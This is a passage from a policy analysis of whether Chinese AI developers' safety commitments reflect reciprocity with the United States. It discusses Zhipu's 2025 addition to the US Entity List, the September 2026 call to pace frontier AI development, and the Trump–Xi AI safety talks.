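Unlike the other explanations, this one makes Chinese conduct depend on American conduct. But the companies would be responding to a threat, whereas reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint. An American official might welcome caution from either cause, but the policy lessons are opposite. If fear produced the caution, an American promise to hold back would remove some of the reason for it.

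Fear of American restrictions explains Zhipu's conduct less well than that of its competitors. The company was already under American export restrictions when it delayed GLM-5.3, so it had less to lose than Alibaba or Tencent. It could still have lost foreign customers if the United States had restricted the use of its models.

These explanations can all be partly true. I think domestic regulation and rising capability best explain the change in 2026, and imitation explains what the companies chose to publish. Reciprocity may have contributed, but the companies' conduct can be explained without it.

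### Zhipu's addition to the US Entity List

The Entity List decision was the most direct American action against a Chinese signatory. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu and nine related companies to the list, effective the next day. According to Federal Register (2025), it added them because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Exporters now need a licence to supply Zhipu with any item covered by US export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default.

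The rule doesn't mention Zhipu's safety record or its Seoul signature, and it cites no evidence for the military claim. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the company also expected no substantial effect on its business, saying it had all the core technology it needed. Zhipu had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but its growth since then suggests that the damage was at least survivable.

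Calling the listing a betrayal would be unfair. The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments, and nobody offered Zhipu better access to American technology in return for signing. If the company was helping the Chinese military, its promise about dangerous models gave Washington no reason to overlook that help. Beijing is not known to have offered American signatories anything for their promises either.

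Other Chinese companies could see that Zhipu, the only one of them to sign at Seoul, had gained no visible goodwill in Washington. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* explains that when two parties take turns, whoever moves first risks being exploited and has to trust the other. Zhipu moved first among Chinese developers, and the next American move that affected it was a penalty, its addition to the US entity list. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would affect both business confidence and cooperation abroad.

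The same announcement showed that Washington can also use the list to reward cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) reports that the department removed three Indian nuclear research and mining bodies that day to make energy cooperation easier. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said the changes showed there were consequences for supporting China's military and "incentives for working with the U.S." Washington could have offered Chinese developers an incentive for safety work, such as clearer permission for joint testing, without removing Zhipu from the list. In March 2025 it instead listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the CnAISDA network.

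Zhipu's listing did not deter MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments about three weeks later. They may have wanted goodwill in London or Paris, or thought that Zhipu's trouble came from its links to the state and would not affect them. The listing also doesn't explain why Zhipu failed to publish a safety framework that month, since MiniMax and 01.AI, which the January rule didn't name, published nothing either.

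### The September 2026 call to pace AI development

A public exchange about mutual restraint began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend.

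Amodei wanted China to take part. But Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that he also warned a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. On these terms, China would slow down while it was behind, and the United States would keep both its lead and its export controls. The News International notes that some analysts already regard those controls as a form of pacing that America has forced on China.

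Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered two days later. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. President Trump had also played down the idea the day before, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", so Guo's answer doesn't show how Beijing would treat an equal offer from the US government.

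Guo's omissions are more revealing. In Xinhua's report, he neither points out that Chinese developers had already made safety promises nor asks what the Americans would do in return. If Beijing had thought of the company pledges as its side of an exchange, this was a natural moment to do both. The pledges apparently weren't the first thing that came to mind, though a short answer at a press briefing can't cover everything.

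*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, has a section on voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards its proposed principles for AI laws. Steps that slowed Anthropic down or reduced its revenue would give Chinese developers something concrete to match, but it is too early to tell whether any developer will match them.

### The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

The two governments did make some progress on AI that autumn. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought the steps from the September summit, including the new channel for AI incidents, could help prevent disputes from escalating. A working channel could become a modest form of specific reciprocity, with each side reporting its accidents as long as the other did. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI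 tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and added little. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI safety, saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. He also told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what they were.

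US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, which was that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke quotes a narrower version, in which AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and calls this the lowest imaginable bar. The Chinese account doesn't mention the military point. Even if both leaders meant the broader version, it concerns armed forces and would not stop a company in either country from releasing a dangerous model.

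*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes between the United States and China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips.

The Chinese account of the meeting does not connect these talks with the promises that companies had made. Xi used the word "reciprocity" for the relationship as a whole and for cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. In his sentence on AI, he asked only for communication and coordination.
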